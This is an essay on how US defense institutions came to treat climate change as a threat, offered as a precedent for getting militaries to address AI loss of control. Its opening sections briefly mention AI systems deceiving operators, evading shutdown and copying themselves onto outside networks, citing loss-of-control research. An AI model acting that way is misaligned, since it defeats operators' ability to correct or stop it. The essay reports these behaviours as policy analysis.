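# How defense establishments came to treat climate change as a security threat, and what this implies for AI loss of control

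## When does a defense establishment treat something as a threat?

Atmospheric scientists and environmental campaigners raised climate change before defense ministries did, and within about two decades military staffs were including it in their assessments, plans and budgets. Researchers who fear that people could lose control of advanced AI systems now want defense ministries, armed forces, intelligence agencies and the legislators who fund them to take up that danger too. Climate change looks like the obvious precedent, since neither danger comes from an opposing army. How good a precedent it is depends first on what counts as treating something as a threat, and then on what militaries actually did about climate change. Mentioning sea-level rise in a speech counts for something, but for much less than moving a power station because of it.

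### Dangers with no enemy

Climate change and AI loss of control are both diffuse risks, meaning that they have no single enemy, date or place and cause harm through many channels. For example, the sea around a low-lying naval base rises a few millimeters a year, and for a long time a commander has nothing to report. Then ordinary high tides begin to cover the access road. A storm surge that the seawall would once have stopped reaches the electrical substation, and the town where the sailors live floods in the same week that the navy has to send ships to respond to a cyclone abroad.

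With AI, a military headquarters might hand its supply planning to AI agents one step at a time, until staff no longer check the results by hand and the officers who knew the manual method have retired. If somebody then noticed that stockpiles were drifting toward a target no one chose, nobody could stop the system without also stopping deliveries. *AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026), which surveyed 111 practitioners and experts, most of them current or former US officials, reports a similar worry. One respondent feared not knowing "what redundancies AI silently eliminated, and what human skills atrophied."

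Military institutions can deal with slow and uncertain dangers, but much of how they work assumes an adversary. *AI Loss of Control Risk* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, 2026), a paper from the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), a US think tank, quotes the US military's definition of an "indicator," the basic unit of warning intelligence, as an item of information reflecting "the intention or capability of an adversary." The sea has no intentions, and whether an AI system has any is disputed. An AI system that acts as though it has intentions may also be running on the defender's own servers.

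Much therefore depends on framing, the choice of which aspect of an issue to stress, because it affects which causes and remedies come to mind. If climate change is framed as pollution, the remedy is to emit less, which few officers would regard as their job. If it is framed as a "threat multiplier," something that worsens existing sources of instability, a military planner can see work to do. A respondent to the IST survey made a similar point about AI, complaining that it "is framed as a tool to acquire rather than as a strategic environment." Both descriptions can be true, but treating AI as a tool leads officials to a purchasing decision, while treating it as an environment leads them to rethink deterrence and how fast commanders have to decide.

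### What loss of control means

IST's paper defines AI loss of control as a hypothetical state in which a system has diverged so far from the constraints its operators authorized that they can no longer prevent, constrain or reverse outcomes they did not want. The definition depends mainly on this inability to intervene. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues list documented cases of AI systems deceiving their operators and getting around shutdown mechanisms, but in February 2026 they treated these as warning signs of loss of control, not as instances of it.

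They also distinguish losing control *of* AI from losing control *to* AI. People lose control of a system when it bypasses its safety measures, for example by copying itself or connecting to outside networks without authorization. People lose control to AI when they gradually hand over decisions until they cannot take them back, as in the supply headquarters above. Their analogy for both is the Soviet Union. Its citizens gradually ceded property and free speech to the party, and its political system then came to exist mainly to preserve itself.

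Misuse by an adversary is a different problem from loss of control. A terrorist who uses a model to help design a pathogen is a familiar kind of enemy, and the AI system is under his control. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025), a paper on AI and national security, covers terrorism and loss of control under separate headings. The two can overlap, since one of the paper's routes to loss of control is a person who deliberately unleashes a powerful system. Even that person may then be unable to recall it.

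Ordinary malfunction is harder to distinguish from loss of control. When a machine fails at its task, the operator can usually switch it off or restore an earlier version. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), at the AI safety organization Apollo Research, write that loss of control can result from misalignment, meaning that the system pursues goals its designers did not intend, or from a "pure malfunction" with no misaligned goal behind it. In their account, the difference lies in how much damage follows and how hard it is to stop, rather than in whether the system has aims of its own.

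Stix and colleagues grade events by severity and persistence. A "deviation" causes some harm but is fairly easy to contain, and it does less economic damage than US homeland security bodies require to count something as a national event. "Bounded" loss of control does great damage and is difficult, and perhaps very costly, to contain. "Strict" loss of control is permanent and as severe as possible, and the standard example is human extinction. The scheme leaves out the slow transfer of power from people to machines, which Stix and colleagues considered too uncertain to include, so it does not cover everything in IST's definition.

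Loss of control has no agreed definition, and the existing definitions differ substantially. The International AI Safety Report, a consensus document by a large group of experts, reserves the term for cases with no clear path to regaining control. A bill that Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in 2025 defines it far more loosely. Any one of several conditions is enough, including that a system "deviates from rules established by human designers or operators." Read literally, this includes a customer-service chatbot that offers an unauthorized discount. An official who is told that control has been lost, and then learns that it was a case like this, will take the next warning less seriously. Stix and colleagues call this the danger of "crying wolf."

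For a defense audience, the phrase "loss of control" also has other established meanings. In US defense documents, they found, it can refer to an adversary seizing an autonomous or nuclear weapon, to stolen or compromised information, or to mishaps in air combat. If a briefer uses the phrase without defining it, many officers may think of one of these meanings instead.

### Securitization and riskification

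The best-known academic account of how an issue becomes a security matter comes from the 1998 book *Security: A New Framework for Analysis*, by Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde, members of the Copenhagen School. They call this process securitization. A speaker with standing, usually a political leader, claims that something threatens the survival of a thing worth protecting, such as the state. If the relevant audience accepts the claim, the speaker can take exceptional measures outside the normal rules of politics. *'Securitization' revisited* (Balzacq and colleagues, 2016) quotes the book's condition: "the issue is securitized only if and when the audience accepts it as such." A claim that the audience rejects remains only a "securitizing move."

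On this account, the danger need not be real. Buzan, Wæver and de Wilde decline to "peek behind this to decide whether it is really a threat" (quoted in Floyd 2010, *Security and the Environment*). Whether an army has accepted warming as a threat is therefore a separate question from whether warming is dangerous, and evidence for one is not evidence for the other. They thought securitization was usually bad, because emergency politics shuts down debate, though they conceded its tactical appeal "as a way to obtain sufficient attention for environmental problems."

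Climate change fits the scheme badly. Politicians have often described it as a threat to survival, but *Politics for the day after tomorrow*, a study of apocalyptic rhetoric in climate politics, points out that the usual response is piecemeal, technocratic risk management. Exceptional measures are rare. Floyd has offered a usable test for democracies, under which a measure is non-exceptional if non-emergency law already permits it. A navy that uses its ordinary construction budget to raise a pier is clearly taking a non-exceptional measure. If securitization is the only way an issue can enter security policy, then raising the pier doesn't count as security policy, which seems wrong.

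*Securitisation and 'riskification'* (Corry 2012) proposed a second category for such cases. Corry argued that securitization deals with direct causes of harm, and riskification with the conditions that make harm possible. An approaching missile is a direct cause, and the response is to stop it. A base built at sea level is a condition that would let many different storms do damage. It can't be intercepted like a missile, so the response is long-term precaution, such as building higher, dispersing supplies and monitoring tide gauges. Corry held that riskification has its own logic, advantages and dangers, and is not a milder form of securitization. He developed the idea through a critical reading of studies that had declared climate change securitized.

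The distinction between risk and threat is useful, but people who warn about a danger usually mix the two. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues write that even a five percent chance of the worst loss-of-control outcome should compel decision-makers to make it a national security priority. The small probability is risk language, while the focus on the worst case and the claim that it should compel action are threat language. A defense ministry could use this argument to justify emergency powers over AI companies, or only to justify better monitoring and a rule that every automated process keep a manual backup.

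### Five signs of adoption

Audience acceptance is hard to observe. Balzacq and colleagues report that several scholars criticized the original theory for never specifying how to recognize it. One researcher, who studied human and drug trafficking in Central Asia, used a change in policy as the indicator. The objection to this is that policy changes by degrees.

For most defense questions, the acceptance that counts is that of the officials and legislators with the power to act, and it shows up in what their institutions do. Before the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Tony Blair failed to win over the British public but won the vote in Parliament, which was what he needed. Two critics of the Copenhagen School also stress behavior. McDonald (2008), in *Securitization and the Construction of Security*, objected that a theory built on speeches overlooks bureaucratic practice and slow, incremental change.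 Floyd counts a securitization as real only when the relevant actor changes its behavior and cites the threat as the reason.

Since policy does change by degrees, the sensible thing is to put the degrees in order. Five signs, all visible from outside in public documents at least some of the time, run from the least commitment to the most:

1. Leaders mention the risk, in a speech or a strategy document. This costs almost nothing, and a successor can drop it just as cheaply.
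2. Analysts assess it. An intelligence agency or military staff spends working time on how the harm would come about, and puts a judgment in writing that others can check.
3. Planners include it. The risk alters an exercise, a building standard or an operational plan, so that people who never read the assessment act on it anyway.
4. Budget officials assign money to it, which some other program then does not get.
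5. A named office takes responsibility for it. Somebody now has a duty to report on the risk, and a legislator knows whom to summon if nothing has happened.

None of these signs requires emergency powers, so the list applies to riskification as well as securitization. It ranks the signs by the commitment they show, and they can appear in a different order. Engineers may well raise a pier before any minister mentions the climate, and the spending may appear in the accounts as flood repair. An office with no budget can also show less commitment than a well-funded program that no one in particular is responsible for. The signs are most informative together, and a mention is the least reliable on its own.

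US environmental policy in the 1990s shows that officials can call something a security threat without treating it as one. The environment, a broader subject that includes climate change, first appeared in the US National Security Strategy in 1991, and officials under President Clinton regularly spoke of environmental security. Floyd concluded that security practice did not match the rhetoric. She argues that the officials who made the claim were its main beneficiaries, since a new threat can give an institution a purpose or protect its funding. The mismatch alone doesn't prove that motive, because sincere officials also fail to get their way. After 2001, under George W. Bush, the subject all but vanished from the administration's agenda. The Clinton Pentagon did have a deputy under secretary for environmental security, but much of that office's work was cleaning up pollution on the military's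 own bases. A named office is a sign that a defense establishment treats a risk as a threat only if the office is responsible for that risk.

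## Who brought climate change to the military, and why were they believed?

Sherri Goodman, who ran the Clinton Pentagon's environmental security office, later organized the report that gets most of the credit for bringing climate change into American defense planning. Eleven retired generals and admirals signed it in April 2007. Its central idea was about thirty years old by then, and the US Navy had funded climate science for fifty years. Officials had seen earlier versions of the argument and not acted on them, so the question is why they took up this one.

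### Thirty years of argument

Lester Brown, who had founded an environmental research group in Washington called the Worldwatch Institute, argued in his 1977 paper *Redefining National Security* that failing croplands, shrinking fisheries, dwindling oil and a changing climate could endanger nations as surely as foreign armies. In 1983 Richard Ullman, a political scientist at Princeton, wrote in the journal *International Security* that a threat to national security is anything that could drastically lower the quality of life of a country's people within a fairly short time, or seriously narrow the choices open to its government. This definition doesn't require an enemy, so an earthquake can qualify. Climate change does not easily meet the condition about a short time, though, because its harm builds up over decades.

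Jessica Tuchman Mathews, who had worked on President Carter's National Security Council staff, took up the theme in *Foreign Affairs* in 1989. She pointed out that Washington had expanded its definition of "security" in the 1970s to include economics, and could expand it again to include resources, the environment and population. All three writers wanted governments to rank their problems differently, but none of them identified tasks for a military staff.

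The Navy knew the science well because it had paid for some of the founding work. The political scientist Neta Crawford recounts in *The US Navy and Climate Change* that the Office of Naval Research funded Roger Revelle, Gilbert Plass and, in part, Charles Keeling, whose measurements showed carbon dioxide in the air rising steadily. Revelle had served seventeen years in the Navy. When he asked a House committee for research money in 1956, half a century before the generals' report, he presented climate change as a matter of military rivalry. He told members that warming might open the Arctic Ocean to shipping and make the Russians "a great maritime nation."

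In 1990 Terry P. Kelley wrote a study at the US Naval War College on how global warming would affect the Navy. Changes in the temperature and salinity of seawater would alter how sound travels, and so how well sonar could find enemy submarines. Rising seas might shift some target beaches 100 kilometers inland, so amphibious forces would need new equipment and tactics. Kelley recommended that the Navy lead the Pentagon's research on warming and redesign its bases and ships over the long term. Kelley also had a budgetary motive. The Cold War was ending, politicians wanted a "peace dividend," and Kelley urged the Navy to include climate change in its planning before other claimants took the money.

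This was far more practical than the essays, but it concerned one service's ships and shores. Later naval work was similar. A meeting at the Naval Ice Center in July 2000 led to a report comparing four models of the Arctic, all of which predicted less and thinner ice. The strategic worry was again about tracking submarines. Military analysts assessed climate change well before 2007, but they treated it as an operating condition, like weather, and nobody responsible for national strategy had to take a view on it.

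### An office built around clean-up

Goodman came to environmental work through nuclear weapons. In 1987 she joined the staff of the Senate Armed Services Committee, where she oversaw the plants that made plutonium, tritium and uranium for bombs. In a podcast interview, Columbia Energy Exchange's *The U.S. Military is Taking the Fight to Climate Change*, she said that all of those plants failed on environmental, safety or health grounds during her first year, and that her career "went from weapons to waste." She moved to the Pentagon in 1993, aged 34, as the first deputy under secretary for environmental security.

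In her 2024 book *Threat Multiplier*, Goodman recalls many soldiers, generals and civilians who regarded environmental protection as "mission creep." They cooperated mainly because the law obliged them to, as she explained in *The U.S. Military's Environmental Awakening* (2024), an episode of the podcast Talking Policy. At one point the Army had to stop some of its training because it had failed to protect the red-cockaded woodpecker, an endangered bird that nests in the pine forests of southeastern bases. Trainers found that they could leave the nesting trees standing and use them as obstacles in exercises, which preserved the bird's habitat and allowed the training to resume.

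Her office also worked abroad. It joined Norway in helping Russia build a cask for unloading liquid waste from decommissioned nuclear submarines before the waste could leak into Norwegian fishing grounds. Goodman called this sort of work "preventive defense." This also brought her into contact with senior commanders. She remembers that General Anthony Zinni and Admiral Joseph Prueher, who both later sat on her board, took part in the office's conferences.

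Climate change was a small part of all this, and she says the office saw it as a matter of energy use and emissions. She announced in a Department of Defense text from the period that the department had cut its total energy use by 36 percent since 1990. Some of the cut came from closing bases, which the Pentagon was doing anyway.

### Kyoto as a limit on flying hours

In 1997 governments were negotiating the Kyoto Protocol, a treaty under which industrialized countries would limit their greenhouse gas emissions. The Pentagon's leaders now had to think about climate change, and they saw a threat to their fuel supply. In a September 5 background paper that Crawford quotes, the Defense Department warned that with a 10 percent cut in fuel, the Air Force might lose 210,000 flying hours a year, and fighter and bomber crews would "be unable to maintain full combat readiness." Defense officials conceded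 in the same paper that climate change "may be a serious threat to the nation's long-term interests," but they still wanted a national security provision in the treaty.

*Climate Treaty* (1997), an official's memo from that November, records that the Pentagon had sought a blanket exemption for all military operations and training, but no other agency or White House office supported it. The State Department strongly resisted raising the matter at Kyoto in any form. Defense officials then said they would work on a package of alternatives. They wanted the treaty to exclude fuel for military ships and aircraft on international journeys, and emissions from multinational operations, which they considered to include all overseas training. They also wanted a promise that any domestic climate program would exempt operations and training.

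They got much of the package. On December 11 the parties decided to exclude emissions from international ship and aircraft fuel, and from multilateral operations under the UN Charter, from national totals and have countries report them separately. A year later an internal administration paper, *Climate Treaty and National Security* (1998), summarized the position. The administration had also determined that domestic measures would not impair military operations and training, although emissions from training at home would still count toward the national total. The stakes for the climate were small, since by the paper's figures the Pentagon used about 72 percent of the federal government's energy and the government used almost 2 percent of the country's, so the military's share was about 1.4 percent.

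The National Security Archive, a group that publishes declassified documents, says the United States pushed for these exclusions because the Pentagon insisted on them. Its researcher Burkely Hermann, quoted in the legal history blog post *National security and climate change* (2022), adds that the exclusions were narrower than either the Pentagon or the treaty's critics wanted. According to IPS News, two of those critics, former defense secretaries Dick Cheney and Frank Carlucci, signed a letter to Clinton warning that the treaty would hamstring American military operations around the world.

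According to NCPA, a free-market think tank, Goodman joined the leaders of the four services in asking for the exemption. If so, the person who later persuaded generals to call climate change a threat had earlier helped to protect the armed forces from a climate treaty. An official can believe both that warming is dangerous and that fighter pilots need to fly. But an officer who first heard about climate change in 1997 probably heard about it as a plan to restrict military flights. The United States never ratified the protocol, so the feared cuts never came, but the association remained when people raised the subject again.

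### Eleven retired officers

Goodman left the Pentagon in 2001. Two years later a Pentagon office commissioned a scenario of abrupt climate catastrophe, which officials quickly played down. By 2006 Goodman was general counsel of CNA, a nonprofit that analyzes military operations, and she began calling generals and admirals she knew. She told BuzzFeed News for a late 2015 profile, *Meet The Woman Whose Two-Word Catchphrase Made the Military Care About Climate*, that she asked each of them to look at the subject even if he was skeptical, and that they all said yes. She has also said on The Cipher Brief that she "was asked" to look at the question, so the initiative may not have been hers alone.

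The result was *National Security and the Threat of Climate Change*, by the CNA Corporation (2007). Accounts differ on how long it took. The Wilson Center's *National Security and the Threat of Climate Change* (2007), which summarizes an event with three of the officers, reports that work began in September 2006 and that deliberations lasted eight months, while Goodman now says it took a year. CNA dates publication to April 15, 2007, which would make it closer to seven months. The text refers to "a dozen" officers but lists eleven.

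Eight of the eleven had retired as four-star officers and the other three as three-star officers. Gordon Sullivan, the chairman, had been chief of staff of the Army. Zinni had commanded US forces in the Middle East, and Prueher had commanded those in the Pacific before becoming ambassador to China. Richard Truly had flown the space shuttle and run NASA. The people who briefed the group included James Hansen, NASA's best-known climate scientist, a retired general on the National Intelligence Council, a British Foreign Office adviser and a former aluminum executive. The group also traveled to Britain to see what the government there was doing.

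Goodman's staff asked the board what conditions climate change might create that would endanger the United States, how those conditions would affect its interests, and what the country should do. The questions covered the next thirty to forty years because new military capabilities take that long to develop. Most politicians consider that too far off to plan for, but people who order ships routinely plan that far ahead.

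The officers also agreed on what to avoid. Vice Admiral Paul Gaffney (2007) listed the board's "rules of the road" in *National Security and the Threat of Climate Change*, the slides for a talk he gave that November. Members should not lay blame, make political statements or pretend to be climate scientists, and they should stay within their "comfort zone." In their letter to readers, the officers proposed "moving beyond the arguments of cause and effect," so a reader who doubted that humans were warming the planet could accept most of what followed.

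The board found that climate change posed a serious threat to national security, acted as a threat multiplier in volatile regions, would add to tensions even in stable ones, and was linked to energy dependence. It addressed most of its five recommendations to existing institutions. It wanted intelligence agencies to include climate in a National Intelligence Estimate, their formal joint judgment on a subject, and the White House to address it in the National Security Strategy. It also wanted the next Quadrennial Defense Review, the Pentagon's regular four-year look at its forces, to examine whether the military could cope with the consequences. It asked the Defense Department to assess what rising seas and storms would do to its bases over thirty to forty years, and regional commanders to help poor countries prepare. Officials could act on most of this with their existing staff and schedules.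 Of the five signs of adoption, the board asked for mentions, assessments and plans. Its summary did not name a sum of money or a new office.

The board even recommended that the United States help stabilize the climate and set long-term targets for cutting emissions, which was close to what Kyoto's opponents had fought. In 1997, defense officials had warned that burning less fuel would weaken the force, but the officers on the board wrote that combat units would be "more capable and less vulnerable" if they needed less of it. The wars in Iraq and Afghanistan had shown the danger of relying on fuel deliveries. Goodman says that eight in ten convoys there carried supplies such as fuel and water, along roads where insurgents planted bombs.

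### What the multiplier multiplies

Goodman says she proposed the phrase "threat multiplier" and it stuck. It echoed "force multiplier," a term officers used constantly in the 1990s for something, such as satellite navigation, that makes the same number of troops more effective. A threat multiplier similarly makes existing dangers worse.

If climate change multiplies existing dangers, it makes a large danger much larger but adds nothing where there was no danger to begin with. The same storm can therefore affect security very differently in two places, depending on how well each government copes. The board noted that the United States absorbed the people displaced by Hurricane Katrina with considerable turmoil but without economic or political collapse, and it expected poorer states to do worse.

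General Charles Wald, a former deputy commander of US forces in Europe, whose area then included most of Africa, used Nigeria as an example. The state was already weak. Lagos had about 17 million people, and he described his drive in from the airport as "just short of anarchy." Few people had reliable electricity, clean water or health care. If the sea rose and storms grew stronger along the Niger Delta, where 20 million people lived, millions might have to leave, and the government would have nowhere to put them and no way to organize their departure. The same storms would damage the delta's oil installations, so the state would lose its main income just when it needed to spend more. The displaced would move into other parts of a country already divided between Muslims and Christians, where local quarrels over land and jobs would become religious ones and fighting would become a real possibility.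 The US government would then take an interest, since the board expected Africa to supply 25 to 40 percent of America's oil by 2015, a forecast that the US shale boom soon overturned.

The weather does only part of the damage in this chain. A government with savings could withstand the loss of oil revenue, and one with functioning public services could house the displaced. This fits Corry's distinction between direct causes of harm and the conditions that make harm possible, which helps explain why the phrase appealed to planners. They already had plans for unrest in West Africa, and the officers were telling them to expect more of it than they had planned for.

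The board also thought the process had already happened once, in Darfur in western Sudan, where drought had turned farmland and pasture into desert. In the CNA report, herders move south in search of water and clash with farmers, but in the Wilson Center's summary of Wald's remarks, farmers move onto the herders' land. The discrepancy may be the note-taker's error, but in both versions drought leads to migration and migration leads to war. The story is equally coherent whichever group moves, which is a reason to be a little wary of it.

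Joshua Busby (2020), in *It's Time We Think beyond "Threat Multiplier" to Address Climate and Security*, recognized that the phrase "threat multiplier" let people acknowledge a link between climate and conflict while avoiding the charge of environmental determinism, the view that climate causes wars on its own. But he complained, in the copy of his essay posted on Climate Diplomacy, that it leaves out which combinations of factors are dangerous. If analysts can say only that "bad things go together," they have little to offer an official who must decide where to spend money. Wald's chain of events in Nigeria is specific enough to suggest several remedies, such as protecting the oil installations or preparing places for people to go, but that detail came from his knowledge of the country and not from the phrase.

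### Acting before the evidence is complete

People still quote Sullivan, who said "We never have 100 percent certainty" and warned that if you wait for it, "something bad is going to happen on the battlefield."

The reasoning starts from the danger of delay. An officer who waits for every report to agree before moving his troops has still made a decision, and the enemy moves in the meantime. The board also took a wide range of estimates for sea-level rise as evidence of varying degrees of risk, whereas a politician might conclude from it that the experts had not made up their minds. General Paul Kern said at the Wilson Center event that military planners look at the extremes and prepare alternatives from the worst case to the best.

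They could also point to a Cold War precedent. The United States had spent billions of dollars to prevent a Soviet missile attack, which the report calls "the very definition of a low probability/high consequence event." Sullivan said unchecked climate change looked more like a high probability, high consequence event. Precaution makes sense when it costs less than the harm it would avert multiplied by the chance of that harm. After spending so much on an unlikely threat, the country would find it hard to justify spending nothing on one it expected.

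This argument works well against the excuse that nobody should act until the science is settled, but it is a much weaker guide to what to do. It doesn't establish how much to spend or on what, and a commander who moves early on a false report can also lose a battle. In April 2007, American troops were in the fifth year of a war that their government had justified with mistaken intelligence about Iraqi weapons, which showed the harm that acting on incomplete information can do.

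People who quote Sullivan tend to leave out his partial answer. A commander should act "based on the trend line," he said, and for climate the trend line was very clear. The board cited carbon dioxide levels higher than at any time in 650,000 years and an average warming of 1.3°F, plus or minus 0.3°F, over the twentieth century. How far the trend would go and how it would affect particular countries remained uncertain. Anyone who applies the argument to another danger needs a comparable measured trend, because without one the argument would justify acting on almost any sufficiently frightening story.

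### From multiplier to catalyst

Goodman reconvened the CNA Military Advisory Board for an update, *National Security and the Accelerating Risks of Climate Change* (2014). The board now had sixteen members, including one British admiral and five of the original eleven members. They wrote that in many areas the effects of climate change would do more than multiply existing threats and would become "catalysts for instability and conflict."

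The new word, "catalyst," is stronger than "multiplier" because a multiplier needs an existing danger to work on, while a catalyst, in ordinary speech, sets something off. Kathleen Mogelgaard, reporting on the launch in *Among Climate Threats, Military Leaders See Population Growth, Natural Resources as Key Factors* (2014), read it as describing "a more direct and immediate risk." The officers also wrote in 2014 that climate change was "already accelerating instability" in vulnerable regions, whereas in 2007 they had written mostly about what might happen over several decades.

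They explained the greater urgency by noting that Arctic ice in 2012 had covered over a million square miles less than its historic average. The world had also gained more than half a billion people since they began work on the first report, and hundreds of millions had settled in cities and on coasts. These are good reasons to think that more people were exposed to greater physical hazards, but they don't show whether climate had begun to play a more direct part in starting wars.

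The Pentagon's 2014 Quadrennial Defense Review adopted the board's phrase, calling the effects of climate change "threat multipliers," in the same year that the board decided the phrase was too cautious.

### Why officials listened

The 2007 report prompted Senators John Warner, a Republican, and Hillary Clinton, a Democrat, to have the Senate Armed Services Committee ask the Pentagon to assess climate risks and include them in its strategy, and legislation followed. *Climate Change as a "Threat Multiplier"* (Sherri Goodman and Baudu, 2023), a history of the term, traces its spread through American security documents and into foreign and international policy. This evidence shows that people used the phrase, but whether they believed it is harder to establish, and much of the inside story comes from Goodman herself, in interviews, a memoir and a history published by a center she helped to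 found.

Most people explain the officers' influence by their rank. Marc Levy, a political scientist at Columbia University, told BuzzFeed News that it was "a crucial innovation to have military leaders saying this," and that it undercut climate denialists. Rank would have mattered inside the military hierarchy, where some of the colonels reading the report in 2007 would have served under the men who wrote it. Retirement also helped, because the officers could speak without clearing their words with the Bush administration. They were fairly careful to stay within their expertise. Wald talked about Africa and Prueher about the Pacific, where they had held command, and the board left the atmosphere to the scientists. Survey experiments have since tested whether a military messenger moves the general public, but the first audience that mattered in 2007 was a much smaller group of military personnel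 and committee members.

The officers' initial doubts probably made them more credible, because people who had changed their minds were hard to dismiss as campaigners. Gaffney's slides describe the board as moving from "skepticism" to "focus," and Goodman recalls that several members doubted human activity was raising temperatures at all. One convert, Truly, had been NASA's administrator while Hansen was first raising the alarm and had paid little attention. "I wasn't convinced by a person or any interest group," he said. "It was the data that got me."

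But some members were already concerned about climate change before the board's briefings. Truly changed his mind in the years after 1997, when he took over the government's renewable energy laboratory, so he was already convinced when the board first met. Wald had led a review of threats to his command from 2003 and concluded that climate change posed a serious risk. Goodman also chose all of the members herself. Some of them did change their minds, but that doesn't show that months of briefings would convert a random sample of generals.

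Levy and Busby both point to the modesty of the causal claim. In Levy's words, the officers "weren't saying climate change was driving everything," so a skeptical reader could accept "multiplier" without agreeing that drought causes war. The rest of the report was not always so careful. The board predicted "widespread political instability" across many Asian, African and Middle Eastern nations, Admiral Joseph Lopez said that climate change would "extend the war on terror," and Sullivan called it "inevitable." Modesty can explain why the phrase spread, but it doesn't explain well how a document with a fairly alarming summary was received. Lopez's remark suggests that it may have mattered more that the officers tied climate change to a war their readers were already fighting.

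Goodman drew on her knowledge of the institution in almost every choice. She knew whom to call and which documents the Pentagon had to produce on a schedule and would need to fill. She had once worked for the committee that acted on the report. Asked years later how to make change last, she told Talking Policy that the best advice she got at the Pentagon was to put it into directives, because those survive elections. An environmental group could have hired a retired general to sign a letter, but it would have had trouble writing recommendations that a defense planner could use directly.

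The timing also helped. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the UN's scientific assessment body, released the first two parts of a major report in February and early April 2007. Democrats had taken control of Congress in January. President Bush had just called climate change a "serious challenge" in his State of the Union address, and the board quoted him. On April 17, the British foreign secretary, Margaret Beckett, chaired the UN Security Council's first debate on climate change. Some developing countries doubted that the subject belonged there, but David Thomas of the British Embassy credited the debate and the CNA report together with drawing attention to the issue.

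Goodman says the board released its report just before the Security Council met, and British officials had been involved from early on, as briefers and as hosts in London. The organizer therefore arranged part of what looks like lucky timing, which makes the two explanations hard to separate.

Two earlier attempts help a little to explain why the board was believed. Kelley's 1990 study was at least as specific about military consequences as anything the board wrote, but it had no famous names behind it and appeared when politicians were looking for defense cuts. In the 1990s Goodman had a senior post, access to commanders and a sympathetic White House, yet work on climate change went no further than energy accounting and a fight over exemptions, so inside knowledge was clearly not enough by itself. By 2007 the request had changed. In 1997 climate policy had threatened to take fuel and flying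 hours away from the armed forces, while the board's officers were mostly asking them to plan, which was already part of their job.

The 2014 update suggests that rank was not enough either. The board was larger, Goodman was still in charge, and the foreword was signed by Leon Panetta, Obama's former defense secretary, and Michael Chertoff, Bush's former homeland security secretary. Yet the officers wrote that they were "dismayed" at how polarizing the subject had become. Critics could also point out that their sponsor, the Energy Foundation, funded clean-energy work. Admirals had by then been calling climate change a security problem for seven years, which had made it easier to discuss inside the Pentagon but had done little to stop it becoming a partisan issue outside.

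## Which scenarios did planners use, and which did they disown?

Four years before the generals' report, the Pentagon paid two consultants for a study that followed a far worse future, a single catastrophe, year by year. Its officials then distanced themselves from the result. In 2007 two think tanks described three futures of increasing severity, and in 2008 the intelligence agencies worked from a middle-of-the-range projection. A fourth approach, which the CNA board had asked for, starts from a particular military base and works out what would flood. Officials publicly dismissed only the first of these, which suggests that worst cases fail with defense audiences, though the record supports only part of that conclusion.

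### A cooling that starts in 2010

Andrew Marshall, who ordered the 2003 study, had run the Pentagon's internal think tank, the Office of Net Assessment, for three decades. He told the Associated Press that he wanted to know whether rapid climate change would help or harm the countries it affected, whether it would make them more or less stable, and what conditions American forces might face. The Pentagon paid about $100,000 for the study and gave the work to Peter Schwartz, a former head of planning at Shell, and Doug Randall, his colleague at Global Business Network, a California consultancy.

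Schwartz and Randall (2003) based the scenario in *An Abrupt Climate Change Scenario and Its Implications* on the slowing of an ocean current. Warm, salty water flows north through the Atlantic, loses heat to the air, becomes denser, and sinks, which draws more warm water north behind it. Fresh water is less dense than salt water, so if melting ice and extra rain dilute the surface, less water sinks and the current slows. Northern Europe then loses part of its heating, which is how global warming could in principle make some places colder.

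From several precedents, the planners chose an event 8,200 years ago, when Greenland cooled by roughly 5°F and the cold lasted about a century. In severity, it fell between the cooling of about 12,700 years ago, when Greenland cooled by at least 27°F and stayed cold for more than a thousand years, and the much milder Little Ice Age, which ended in the nineteenth century.

They then set a similar event in the near future. In their scenario, the current collapses in 2010, and by 2020 northern Europe is as much as 6°F colder, gets nearly 30 percent less rain and has a climate "more like Siberia's." A table lists the political consequences by year: Scandinavians move south in 2012, Russia joins the European Union in 2018, France and Germany skirmish over access to the Rhine in 2022, and American and Chinese naval forces confront each other in the Persian Gulf in 2025.

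Schwartz and Randall linked climate to war through "carrying capacity," the number of people that the land and its economy can support. When carrying capacity falls below the population, they argued, people fight over what is left. They took this idea from the archaeologist Steven LeBlanc and summarized it as "Every time there is a choice between starving and raiding, humans raid." Schwartz and Randall acknowledged a long academic dispute over whether scarcity causes wars by itself or only sets off existing quarrels, but their table of dated conflicts does not reflect it.

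The scientists Schwartz and Randall consulted warned that the changes would most likely occur in only a few regions and might be considerably smaller. Schwartz and Randall reported both warnings on the first page and added that the scenario was "not the most likely." Later they wrote that many scientists would also think it came too soon. But one caption says that a collapse of the ocean current "may be imminent," and near the end they proposed asking "When will this happen?" instead of "Will this really happen?" Someone who read only the end could fairly take the study for a forecast, though the opening reads like a stress test.

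Wallace Broecker, the geochemist who first linked the Atlantic current to abrupt climate change, thought the scientists' warnings about the scenario were too mild. In *Future Global Warming Scenarios*, a letter to *Science*, Broecker (2004) accepted that enough warming might shut the current down, but said this would more likely take a century than a decade. The ancient coolings had probably followed sudden floods from huge lakes at the edge of a retreating ice sheet. No full global model had reproduced their immense effects. Broecker suspected that spreading sea ice had amplified them, and a warmer world would have less sea ice. He also objected to exaggerated scenarios in general, writing that they "serve only to intensify the existing polarization over global warming."

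The seven recommendations are tame by comparison, and a Pentagon official could have funded most of them without believing the scenario. Schwartz and Randall wanted better climate models, better models of the effects on food, water and energy, and measures of which countries were most vulnerable. They also wanted water management that would be useful in any climate, rehearsals of emergency responses, and studies of particular places. The one exotic proposal was to study ways of controlling the climate, for example by releasing heat-trapping gases if the planet became too cold.

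### From *Fortune* to *The Observer*

The study first reached the public through the business magazine *Fortune*, after the Pentagon agreed to share the unclassified report. David Stipp wrote in the magazine that the report "doesn't pretend to be a forecast" (quoted in Boing Boing, 2004). His article was dramatic, though still recognizably about a planning exercise. He compared the climate to a canoe that tilts gradually and then flips over, and told readers that they were worrying about the risk as little as they had about al Qaeda before 9/11.

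On February 22, 2004, the British Sunday paper *The Observer* described the same document as a secret report that American defense chiefs had suppressed. The story, reprinted in the Mail & Guardian as *Disaster looms* (2004), predicted that major European cities would sink beneath the sea and nuclear conflict would erupt. In Schwartz and Randall's scenario, however, a storm breaks through Dutch levees and makes "a few key coastal cities such as The Hague unlivable." More countries acquire nuclear weapons and nuclear-armed neighbors skirmish, but their table of conflicts contains no nuclear war.

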